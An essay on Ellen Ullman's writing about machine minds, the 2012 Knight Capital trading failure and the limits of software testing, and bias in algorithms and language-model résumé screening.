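# Ellen Ullman on algorithms and machine intelligence in the 2010s

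## Who Ullman is and her early case against machine minds

Ellen Ullman (born 1949) is an American writer and former computer programmer. Her essays and memoirs are about how software affects the people who write it and the people who live with it. In the 2010s, she argued in a newspaper op-ed (2012), a book (2017) and several interviews that programs contain their makers' assumptions and that even the makers no longer fully understand the programs. Those arguments grew out of an older one about whether a machine could have a mind at all, which she published in 2002 and republished in 2017.

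### Career and books

Ullman studied English and never imagined going into technology, she recalled in *a life in code*, a Knowledge at Wharton radio interview about her 2017 book. In 1972 she was working with the Ithaca Video Project, a group that made documentaries with the Sony Portapak, the first video recorder that individuals could use. Six years later, in San Francisco, she saw an early home computer, the TRS-80, in a Radio Shack window and bought it without much thought. She told the writer Morgan Meis in October 2017 that she had wondered whether it could serve art or social action, as the Portapak had. She had to program the computer to use it, so she taught herself how. Businesses were short of programmers, and she took a job that turned into a career of twenty-odd years.

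Ullman described herself to Knowledge at Wharton as "an ordinary computer programmer" and compared her role to that of the altos in a chorus. She never did AI research. Her writing on artificial intelligence draws on two decades of finding faults in working software and on her later interviews with AI researchers.

Her memoir of that working life, *Close to the Machine*, came out in 1997. Two novels followed, and then *Life in Code: A Personal History of Technology* (2017), which combines new essays with older ones dating back to 1994 and opens each with the year it was written. Lebkowsky and Ullman (2017) discussed how the book came together in an online conversation, *Ellen Ullman, Life in Code*, where Ullman called it a "stop-motion personal history" of the internet and programming. The book has a gap of several years, during which she was writing a novel, and she had sworn off technology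 as a subject until her editor persuaded her to return to it. She republished the older essays in the 2017 book after revising at least some of the wording.

### Four terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a task. In *Outside of Time*, the 1994 essay that opens the book, Ullman describes a computer program as an algorithm that a person has to write down in order and in a strict syntax. Her first programming instructor used the example of a cake recipe, which has ingredients, a sequence of steps, and branches, such as beating for three minutes with a countertop mixer or four with a hand-held one. In later writing she also uses "algorithm" loosely, for any software that sorts, ranks or decides.

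Machine learning is a way of building a program without writing the rules by hand. Engineers start with a calculation that contains many adjustable numbers, run it on examples, called training data, and keep adjusting the numbers until the outputs fit. The result is a model, a fixed calculation whose behavior depends on those numbers.

To filter junk mail with hand-written rules, a programmer would list suspicious phrases and block every message that contains one. With machine learning, the programmer would instead collect thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and the adjustment process would find which combinations of words go with junk. The AI whose failure Ullman described in 2002 ran on hand-written rules.

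### "Programming the Post-Human"

While she was writing the essay for *Harper's Magazine*, Ullman explained her motive in a conversation excerpted as *Newish interview with Ellen Ullman*. Engineers were announcing that they would soon create life, and she thought the definition of "alive and sentient" too important to leave to them. (Sentience is the capacity to feel, for example pleasure or pain.)

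The essay appeared in October 2002. Much of it draws on a panel at Stanford in April 2000, where the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked a group of technologists whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The "post-human" of the title is such a successor, a nonbiological, sentient being more capable than people. Ullman sat in the balcony muttering that the speakers were leaving something out, and the essay is her attempt to work out what. She argues that over half a century, computer science has described human beings as computers, as ants and as accidents.

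The comparison with computers dates from the first years of computing. Ullman examines how it works through a close reading of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and a Nobel laureate in economics. Simon starts by separating natural things, which are what the laws of nature make them, from artificial things, which somebody designs to reach a goal. He then defines an artifact as an interface between an object's inner makeup and its surroundings. Ullman accepts this much but objects to his next remark, that the definition fits anything adapted to its situation, including evolved creatures. By the sixth page, she observes, Simon has moved human beings from the natural category to the artificial one, though no one has yet created artificial life.

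Simon then recommends studying computers the way a naturalist studies rabbits or chipmunks, because computers seem to share properties with the human nervous system. Ullman calls this circular because Simon assumes the mind is like a computer, then proposes studying computers to learn about the mind. She finds the same loop in later AI and cognitive science, including the work of a Berkeley psychologist who studied squirrels. The psychologist said she knew almost nothing about computers before her research led her to work with robots.

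The charge is fair against anyone who assumes the likeness from the start. It has less force against a researcher who writes a program as a guess about how people think, uses it to predict what they will do, and then tests the predictions by observing people, because those observations come from outside the loop. Ullman's historical observation is stronger. In the 1970s, programs were large central blocks of instructions, and researchers described the mind as a central, logical processor. By the 1990s, programmers were writing small "objects" that passed messages to one another, and researchers had begun to describe the mind as the product of many small interacting parts. She suspects that theories of mind were following fashions in programming.

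The ants also come from Simon, who describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant is simple, but its path is complicated because the beach is complicated. Simon proposes to explore the same idea with "human being" in place of "ant". Roboticists took from this the idea of emergence, in which many simple interactions produce organized behavior that nobody designed. Some of them expected sentience to emerge once machines became complex enough. Ullman, a programmer, answers that chips double in power on a regular schedule, a trend known as Moore's Law, but they need instructions, and "there is no Moore's Law for software." In her experience, a large cloud of interacting objects crashes instead of organizing itself, and a person has to work out why.

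The third description came from researchers in artificial life, who wrote software creatures that copied themselves and adapted. They regarded life on Earth as one accidental sample of many possible kinds. One of them, Thomas Ray, listed only two properties of life, self-replication and open-ended evolution. Ullman thought that by this stage researchers had left the living world out of the study of life altogether.

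Ullman thinks all of this leaves out the body. She once pressed Cynthia Breazeal, the maker of Kismet, a robot whose face displays simulated emotions, to define "alive". Breazeal asked in return whether a thing has to eat and go to the bathroom to be alive. Ullman thought it over for some time and concluded that perhaps it does. In her account, intelligence evolved as one strategy among many for staying alive, and feeling comes from a particular body's struggle to go on living, so it can't be transferred to silicon.

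She also argues that our sense of being individuals comes from recognizing others as individuals. Mammals survive by reading one another's inner states, and a human infant, born helpless, must quickly learn to tell one person from another. When she put this to Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, he said that none of his robots could recognize their own kind.

### The robot at dinner

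Ullman extended the argument to cooking in *Dining with Robots* (2004, reprinted in 2017). While making a beef sauté from a Julia Child cookbook, she remembered her instructor's cake and tried to imagine the recipe as a program. She would have to define "important guests" and a "nice brown" crust, and every definition required more definitions. The suggestion of a good red Bordeaux was even harder to define, since it involved soils, weather, yeast and taste. She connects this problem with the record of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's leading figures, predicted in 1967 that it would substantially solve its central problem within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling that problem one of the hardest in science.

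Some weeks later, while setting the table for a dinner party, Ullman imagined a robot among the guests. It could instantly learn the purpose of every fork, but it would not eat. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had asked whether animals can suffer, and Ullman asked instead what would please a robot. She pictured a clean, steady electric current, regular patterns, and worn parts that could be unplugged and replaced. She told Meis that she had tried to befriend the robot this way and failed, because standardization and consistency are hostile to human pleasures.

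Two days after the party, Ullman was in a supermarket, among unblemished limes, boxed dinners and beeping scanners. The old fear of robots passing for people now seemed to her out of date. She wrote, "Robots aren't becoming us, I feared; we are becoming them."

Ullman's evidence is one shopping trip, and she invented the robot's pleasures based on what engineers want from machines. The causes she names are long working hours, work email at home and the price of good food, none of which depends on a machine having a mind. The passage makes better sense as a complaint about people arranging their lives around efficiency. Ullman read it that way herself in 2017, when she told Meis that people create technology and can resist the damage it does.

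### How the argument has held up

In the 2002 essay, Ullman uses "intelligence" and "sentience" almost as synonyms and roots both in the body. The two terms have since diverged in meaning.

Later developments have undercut Ullman's argument about intelligence. Her evidence was the disappointing record of expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's rules in a narrow field such as oil exploration. They disappointed because a person had to write down every association, and, as her beef recipe shows, the associations never ended. Machine learning removes that labor. A language model trained on an enormous body of text learns the links between Stroganoff, guests and Bordeaux from the way people write about them, and current models can plan her dinner and justify the choice of wine. Her point about Moore's Law fails for a similar reason. Extra computing power now goes into adjusting the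 numbers inside a model, and its abilities grow without anybody writing more rules. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, describes models with capacities that people firmly associated with the human mind only a few years ago.

A defender of Ullman could reply that people who eat wrote the text, so the model's grasp of dinner still depends on bodies. That may be true, but those bodies are not the model's own. Ullman also judged in 2002 that researchers were further than they realized from even a rich simulation of emotional and social life. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) firmly agree with her about machine consciousness, but they grant that language models "can mimic thought and feeling with uncanny skill."

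Whether a machine can feel anything is a separate question, and Ullman's doubt about it is still taken seriously. She knew that convincing behavior proves little. After her talk with Brooks she bought a toy robot cat that whimpered when she ignored it, and she was soon getting up to stroke its plastic head. Then she looked at her real cat and briefly wondered whether its behavior was a trick too. If behavior cannot settle the question, her case has to rest on the argument from the body.

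Ullman makes only part of the case she needs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), writes that an argument of this type must show that ordinary AI systems cannot have some biological property and that consciousness is impossible without it. Ullman makes a reasonable case that Kismet lacks something, since it cannot die and has nothing at stake when its ears droop. But to show that consciousness requires what Kismet lacks, she mostly offers a rhetorical question, asking where sentience would come from if not from the body's desire to live.

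Within weeks, Stephen Talbott pointed out in NetFuture (2002), the newsletter he edited, that desire is already a form of sentience, so Ullman had assumed what she set out to explain. He also noticed that she called evolution a "sloppy programmer", the engineers' own metaphor. In the 2017 text she attributes the phrase to her opponents, writing that evolution is "dismissed as a sloppy programmer", but she leaves his larger objection unanswered. Eleven years after the essay appeared, Mars Hill Audio, an audio journal sympathetic to her unease, likewise found that she had no compelling way to refute the mechanical view.

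Ullman's argument could be repaired by reading "desire to live" as something purely physical, the constant work by which an organism holds itself together. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) defends a similar position in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, arguing that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. According to The Splintered Mind, he proposes that the property machines lack is autopoiesis, in which a system continuously regenerates its own material components. A robot that keeps its battery charged would not meet this condition. Ullman's point about mutual recognition is harder to defend as an account of feeling. It may help explain why people have a sense of self, but an animal that could not tell one of its kind from another might still be in pain.

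The opposing case requires only that nobody can yet rule out that present systems feel something. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes this position in the "constitution" it uses to train them. It is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally, and it considers the issue live enough to call for caution. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) quotes the passage to attack it and insists that AIs feel nothing.

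Ullman ends the 2002 essay by comparing human sentience to a hurricane, too complex for anyone to understand fully by reason. This is hard to reconcile with that much certainty, because a reader who accepts the comparison has little basis for deciding which materials can produce sentience.

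## The 2012 argument that software cannot be fully tested

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes because its software flooded the stock market with trades that no customer had asked for. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. That morning the New York Stock Exchange opened a new trading program, which Knight had changed its software to join. Gandel (2012) pointed out in *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* that the program was partly an attempt to take business away from Knight.

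The software responded to 212 small customer orders with 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time staff stopped it, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, put the final loss above $460 million in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

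Much of the early blame fell on Knight's haste, and the SEC called on firms to test their systems fully before changing any code. Ullman replied the same month, in a New York Times op-ed titled "Errant Code? It's Not Just a Bug", that nobody could fully test such systems.

### The op-ed

In 1994 Ullman had written that every program contains at least one bug, and in the op-ed she explained why. Baratta, a librarian by training who wrote for an open-source website, quotes the core of the argument in *One bug, millions of dollars lost*. Ullman writes that a trading system is a collection of modules that a firm buys from several vendors and connects. The vendors keep their code secret, and each piece of hardware has its own hidden programming. The result is "a tangle of black boxes wired together", and a programmer on one side of a connection can only hope that the programmer on the other side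 got it right.

Ullman also warned, "The 'fix' itself may introduce a new bug." Doug Hill quoted this line when he discussed the op-ed for The Society Pages in September 2012, and he drew the larger lesson that people are not in control of their technologies.

Ullman argues that software cannot be fully tested because a system has too many possible cases for anyone to try them all, and because the buyer of a module cannot look inside it. Her black boxes are ordinary hand-written programs whose owners hide the code, unlike the learned models she worried about later, which even their makers cannot follow.

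### Why nobody can test every case

A program with 60 independent on/off settings has 2^60 possible combinations, or about 1.15 × 10^18. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 36,500 years. A million machines working in parallel could finish in about two weeks, but with 20 more settings they would need more than 36,000 years. A real program's behavior also depends on what data arrives, in what order and when. Programmers gave a similar reason in Fortune's *Why Knight won’t be the only one* (2012), saying that trading software could never be perfect because it has so many lines and variables.

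Given this arithmetic, testing cannot prove that software has no faults, but it can still be useful. Testers choose the cases most likely to fail, and one well-chosen case can expose a serious fault.

Ullman had encountered a much smaller failure early in her career, which she describes in a 2014 essay in *Life in Code*. In 1981 she took over some old programs at a San Francisco department store. They produced only one report, which was meant to tell buyers how sales of an item, such as sandals, had changed since the previous week. The report always showed a change of zero. Someone had reported the fault on the day the system started, about ten years earlier. Six programmers had failed to fix it, although they had twice marked it as fixed.

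Ullman also failed for months. Then she ordered a printout of the code and read it like a book, marking her place with pencils. On January 2, 1982, she saw that the program calculated the weekly change correctly and stored it in a variable with dashes in its name. The next line copied a different variable to the report, one with an underscore in place of a dash. An earlier programmer had created that second variable while debugging, set it to zero and forgotten it.

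More testing would not have helped, because anyone who opened the report could already see the zeros, and a failed test shows that a program is wrong without showing where. The forgotten variable also supports Ullman's warning about fixes, but the story fits poorly with her claim about vendors. Her boss had told the buyers that the fault was in a system the store had bought or leased, when the store's own programmers had written every line.

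### Proof in place of testing

Formal verification can cover all 2^60 cases without testing each one, just as a proof in algebra covers every number. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then constructs a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A second program checks the proof. A reader made this point to Baratta at the time and recommended SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs. The reader conceded that a specification could be wrong, but thought it unlikely that the code would be wrong in a matching way.

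Proving software correct used to require so much expert labor that few firms attempted it. AI is now doing much of that work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proved or refuted all 189 tasks in an established set of small verified programs. The system also proved 1,054 of 2,000 harder statements about working code, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The programs were solutions to programming-contest problems, and the team left out any whose interface carries information over from one call to the next. An order router has to keep track of how many shares it has already traded, so it is harder to put in that form.

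Proving whole projects correct is harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write the code for 43 multi-part projects and prove it correct. The best agent finished 27. Many of the failures involved rules that several modules have to obey together, which is close to the problem Ullman described in 2012, although these agents had the advantage of being able to read every module.

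A mismatched name can be enough to cause a fault between modules. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a system in which one part looked up a permission as "compute.exec", while the official list contained only "compute.code.execute". Each part worked correctly by itself. The developers ran random tests based on a specification that covered both parts, and the 188th test exposed the mismatch. A specification can therefore cover an interface if someone can describe both sides, but a firm that buys a secret module usually can't.

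In a related method, model checking, a program explores the possible states of a simplified model of a system, looking for a sequence of steps that leads to a failure. The AI tool in *Specula* (2026) used it on 48 systems, many of them spread over several machines, and found most of its 249 bugs that way. It reported 89, and developers have so far confirmed 68. This is progress on the interactions Ullman thought hopeless to test, although the result depends on how well the model matches the real system.

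A proof also shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), a team under pressure to release may weaken a specification until the code passes, and a proof will not catch a mistake about which parts of a system to trust if the specification contains the same mistake. Ullman's sales report may be an example. The formula she prints, perhaps in simplified form, divides this week's sales by last week's, which gives 1.02 for a rise of 2 percent. Code that matched this formula perfectly would still need another step to give the buyers the figure they wanted.

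Even a correct proof depends on other software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fed random data to a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software it runs on. Ordinary testing also does better than Ullman's argument might suggest. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a project to prove that the core code of Rust, a widely used programming language, is free of certain memory errors. The project found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, which its report attributes to the testing that Rust's developers already do.

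### Inside Knight's router

Ullman wrote fourteen months before the SEC published its order, Release 70694, so she was working from early news. Readers can check her account against the SEC order, which concerns SMARS, the router that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges.

SMARS once had a feature called Power Peg. A counting function added up the shares already traded for a parent order and stopped Power Peg when the order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where a flag could still switch it on. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was full. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

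In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate the new code. Staff installed it in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On August 1 seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. That made things worse, because the old Power Peg code then ran on those servers too.

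Little of this resembles a tangle of purchased modules. The SEC blames no vendor, and Knight's programmers could read and change the code that failed. After the 2005 change, they could have deleted Power Peg or, instead of testing 2^60 cases, sent it a single order and checked whether it stopped.

Ullman's point about connections holds up better, because another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. The failed repair also fits her warning about fixes. Formal verification would have helped only partly, since a proof about the new code would have applied to seven servers but not to the eighth, which was still running the old code.

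### Complexity or carelessness

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to put controls on the orders they send to exchanges. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011.

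Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, considered the failure to retest in 2005 Knight's worst mistake and the missed server its least serious. Varma also doubted that SMARS needed its own safety checks, since other parts of the system had already checked the orders, and compared the idea to asking for a customer's password again in every routine. The comparison is weak because the orders that reached SMARS were sound and the error arose inside it, so only a check on its output could have caught the error.

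In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, John Allspaw (2013), an engineer in web operations, warned against treating the order as an explanation. He argued that a regulator's job is to compare what a firm did with what the rules require. Listing what people failed to do does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The order does not explain why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code or why someone moved the counting function in 2005. Nor does it establish whether those e-mails had come before and had usually been harmless.

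Allspaw also asked whether anyone would judge Knight's precautions as harshly if it had lost only $1,000. He pointed out that returning to the last working version is a normal response when new code fails. He also quoted Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, who had made a more careful version of Ullman's argument to the SEC. She said that in many accidents every component works as its makers expected, but the components interact in unexpected ways.

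A reader who signed as JC objected that hindsight was not involved. JC said the SEC had required limits at the gateway to the market two years earlier because routers can go out of control. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact and that firms would disagree about what counts as an "appropriate" limit.

JC has the stronger argument about the missing limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders. Allspaw is right that the SEC's order can't show why capable people overlooked all this, and a fair account of the causes would need their testimony.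 But the loss was preventable. Although complexity helps explain why an error got through, it does much less to explain why nothing stopped it for 45 minutes.

### Watchers and open code

Ullman's own remedy also aimed to limit the damage. Advanced Trading's *After Knight Capital's Failed Gambit, Algo Trading Needs a Moat* quotes it at length. She wrote that trading firms should build "watcher" programs, and that the SEC and other regulators should run their own. Her model was the AI programs that credit-card companies use to learn a customer's normal purchases, put an odd charge on hold and ask the customer whether it is valid. A watcher would "slow things down and inform a human being that something seems strange", and the human would then decide what to do.

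The Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC, 2012), a legal organization that supports free software, summarized Ullman's argument as a call for "artificial intelligence, not more testing". That summary leaves out the person who makes the decision and makes Ullman sound more hostile to testing than she was, since she objected to the promise of testing *fully*.

In Knight's case, informing a human being would have added little. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Exchange officials also noticed the strange trades and warned the firm, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication. The useful part of Ullman's proposal is the pause, but it did not require AI. A simple program could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it and shut the router down when they no longer matched. A learning system might be worthwhile for stranger failures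 that nobody had thought to write a rule for, but it would also raise false alarms, as when a card company freezes an account on the owner's first trip to Paris.

The SFLC thought AI watchers would be expensive and might not work. It proposed instead that trading firms build a shared, open infrastructure for high-volume trading, which would reduce errors, make the market more stable and perhaps spare the firms costly regulation. Baratta made a similar argument, citing the open-source maxim that if enough people read the code, every bug is easy to find. Open code would let buyers inspect the modules that Ullman complained were closed to them, and shared installation tools might have revealed the missed server. But access to code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. Knight could read Power Peg's code for nine years after it stopped using it, and six programmers at the department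 store had the faulty line in front of them.

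## Bias in code and the people who write it, 2013 to 2017

Ullman's 2012 op-ed is about software that fails to do what its makers intended. Two later essays in *Life in Code*, "Programming for the Millions" (2016) and "Boom Two: A Farewell" (January 2017), are about software that works as intended and still shuts some people out. The essays make four claims, often without separating them: the people who make software build their own values into it, data about the past carry old exclusions forward, the public cannot see the code, and outsiders who learn to program can change it.

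### Values in classrooms and pitch meetings

In 2013 Ullman enrolled in a free online version of Tim Roughgarden's Stanford course on algorithms. The newspapers were full of Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US government. In a class forum, she asked whether anyone was thinking about how people used the algorithms. She got two replies. One was "Uhm," and the other was that political considerations were "not appropriate" to the course.

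Yet Roughgarden himself advised students in one lecture to make a piece of code as fast as they could if their startup depended on it. Ullman admired his teaching, but she thought the remark showed an unconscious bias about who the course was for and what they would want. She had a similar complaint about a beginners' course from Rice University. Its first required project was a game from an American television comedy, and the instructors assumed students around the world would know the show.

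These episodes are evidence about the culture of programming, but they do not show that any program treats people unfairly. A method for finding the shortest route works the same way whoever teaches it. Ullman's examples of products come closer to showing unfairness. She imagines a newcomer at a design meeting for a delivery app who suggests serving poorer neighborhoods as well as the "select ZIP codes" on the company's list. The newcomer then asks who the "you" in the app's advertising is meant to be. Such an app could have no bugs and still exclude people, because someone chose which ZIP codes it would serve.

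At an event where founders pitched their companies to wealthy investors, a man of about thirty told Ullman about his app, which would scan résumés for applicants who were a good "cultural fit". She told him that employers would use it to pick people like themselves and so keep the industry segregated. He listened and said this might be true. "But I'm not working for society," he added. "I'm working for the company."

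At the same event, Ullman heard a pitch for software that searches MRI scans for anomalies, and she would have talked to its makers about investing if she had had the money. She reasoned that doctors find it tedious to go through scans slice by slice and can easily miss something, while computers don't get tired. So although she objected to the résumé app, she did not oppose automation in general, and she judged each product by whom it would help.

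Ullman was also more careful about hidden code than she sometimes sounded. She told Meis that algorithms are "rife with bias—or might not be," and the public can't tell which because it can't inspect them.

### A biased model without a prejudiced programmer

A program is biased when its results systematically disadvantage some group. In "Programming for the Millions", Ullman imagines one of her new programmers confronting a data scientist: "The answers you arrived at are mired in the bias of the past." The programmer adds that people who did not succeed before are either missing from the databases or included as bad risks.

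This can happen even when no programmer is prejudiced. Suppose 100 insiders and 100 equally able outsiders applied to a firm, which hired 40 of the insiders and 10 of the outsiders. An engineer then builds a model to predict whom the firm would hire from the applicant's group alone. Training gives each group the score *s* that minimizes the total squared error, counting each hire as 1 and each rejection as 0. For the insiders, that error is 40(1 − *s*)² + 60*s*², which is smallest when *s* is 0.40. The same calculation gives the outsiders 0.10.

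Both scores accurately predict what the firm used to do, but neither measures ability. Using them can also widen the gap between the groups. If 100 new applicants from each group compete for 50 places and the firm takes the highest scores, all 50 places go to insiders, whereas the old managers hired 10 outsiders.

The engineer might try to fix this by deleting group membership from the data. Suppose, though, that 90 of the insiders and only 10 of the outsiders went to a certain college, and that the college had made no difference to the firm's past decisions. The firm would have hired 37 of the 100 people who went there (36 insiders and 1 outsider) and 13 of the 100 who did not. A model whose only input is the college will score those who went there 0.37 and the rest 0.13. If the firm then interviews everyone with the higher score, 90 insiders and 10 outsiders will get interviews.

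The original pattern would fail a common legal test, the 80 percent rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. In the example, the outsiders' rate is 25 percent of the insiders'. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe the rule in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

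A better remedy would be to predict how well people do the job. But the firm has performance records only for the 50 people it hired, and 40 of them are insiders. An engineer from the outsiders' group would face the same gap in the records.

### Do the makers matter?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether the engineer or the data contributes more to bias. They recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university boot camp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics performance from the kind of biographical details found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers knew those people's actual scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills. They evaluated 8.2 million predictions in all.

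They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data with a realistic flaw. The data left people out in a non-random way, much as the firm's performance records do. A second group received data without this flaw. The other two groups received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for missing people. To check for gender bias directly, the researchers had the algorithms score candidates who were identical except for gender.

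Flawed data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked harder. The reminder made predictions more accurate but did little about bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of them didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of the engineers who had only been reminded.

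Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minority groups, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This counts against the idea that a more diverse workforce will automatically produce fairer software. The evidence is weaker for race than for gender, because only about 5 percent of the engineers were Black or Latino.

The experiment did show one advantage of mixed teams. Two men were more likely to make similar errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging a mixed pair's predictions canceled more of the error. Ullman hoped for a different benefit, that newcomers would question what a product was for. The engineers in the experiment had no opportunity to do so because they were all given the same quantity to predict.

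### When the goal is the problem

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a health-care algorithm whose bias came from the choice of what to predict. US health systems used it to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assessed about 200 million Americans a year.

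The team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the goal its makers had set, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers can rarely study a commercial algorithm in such detail. The algorithm did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified for the program automatically, and at that threshold Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

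The makers had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had less access to care, and they cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were.

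The researchers then trained new versions of the algorithm to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on its own data for nearly 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

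The cost figures were correct, and cost was a reasonable thing to predict, since the program was partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry predicted it too. Blaming prejudiced programmers or faulty records would therefore be misleading. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the choice of what to predict perhaps the most important decision in building such an algorithm. People make that decision, which supports Ullman's claim that makers' assumptions end up in software, although she usually looked for those assumptions in the makers' personalities and jokes. Her test, asking whom a product would help, might not have exposed the problem, because the care program had the kind of purpose that appealed to her in the MRI software.

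### Hiring by language model

Both studies are now old and concern models built to make a single kind of prediction. Employers have since begun using general-purpose language models to screen résumés. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 of these models, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to call an applicant for a phone screen. Each pair of applicants had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs.

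The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. An earlier field experiment had found a somewhat smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. The later models either showed no clear gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favored women, in one case by 5.80 points.

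Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias in the later stages of training, when they adjust how a model behaves. This is plausible but remains a guess, because their study does not isolate the cause. If it is correct, Ullman was right that makers can put their values into a system, even when the data favors the opposite. But those values were hardly the ones she had met in San Francisco, and in several models a new inequality replaced the old one.

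Other audits have produced different results depending on the test. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model had to choose between two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. The paper also cites a large 2025 experiment in which several models gave lower scores to résumés with Black men's names.

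*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes tests that varied the wording of a job posting across six models. Assertive, achievement-centered wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases that hinted at who was unwelcome lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which most real résumés lack. Still, the result gives some support to Ullman's suspicion of "cultural fit", because an employer can bias a screening system by how it words a job posting.

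### O'Neil's remedies and Ullman's

Ullman's complaints about bias, secrecy and power place her close to the AI-ethics critique, the view that the main harm of AI is present injustice. One of its best-known statements is *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance. O'Neil argues that secret, large-scale scoring systems punish people who are already disadvantaged. In October 2017 a participant in the online discussion with Lebkowsky and Ullman wrote that O'Neil's book shows analysts replacing people's lives with whatever data they can easily see. He asked whether this was part of what Ullman meant by people becoming like robots, and she answered, "Yes."

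Ullman's and O'Neil's writings show that they agreed, though a single word is weak evidence of it. The health-care algorithm, which used spending as a measure of sickness, is a good example of what both women feared. Ullman paid more attention than O'Neil to life around the technology companies. In "Boom Two" she describes a grocery deliverer of about fifty who worked seventy hours a week and barely got by, in a neighborhood where engineers worked the same hours for hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

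They differ more over what to do. O'Neil wants independent experts to audit algorithms and governments to regulate them. Some governments have since begun to do this. Gao and colleagues report that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and that the European Union classes AI used in recruitment as high-risk. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

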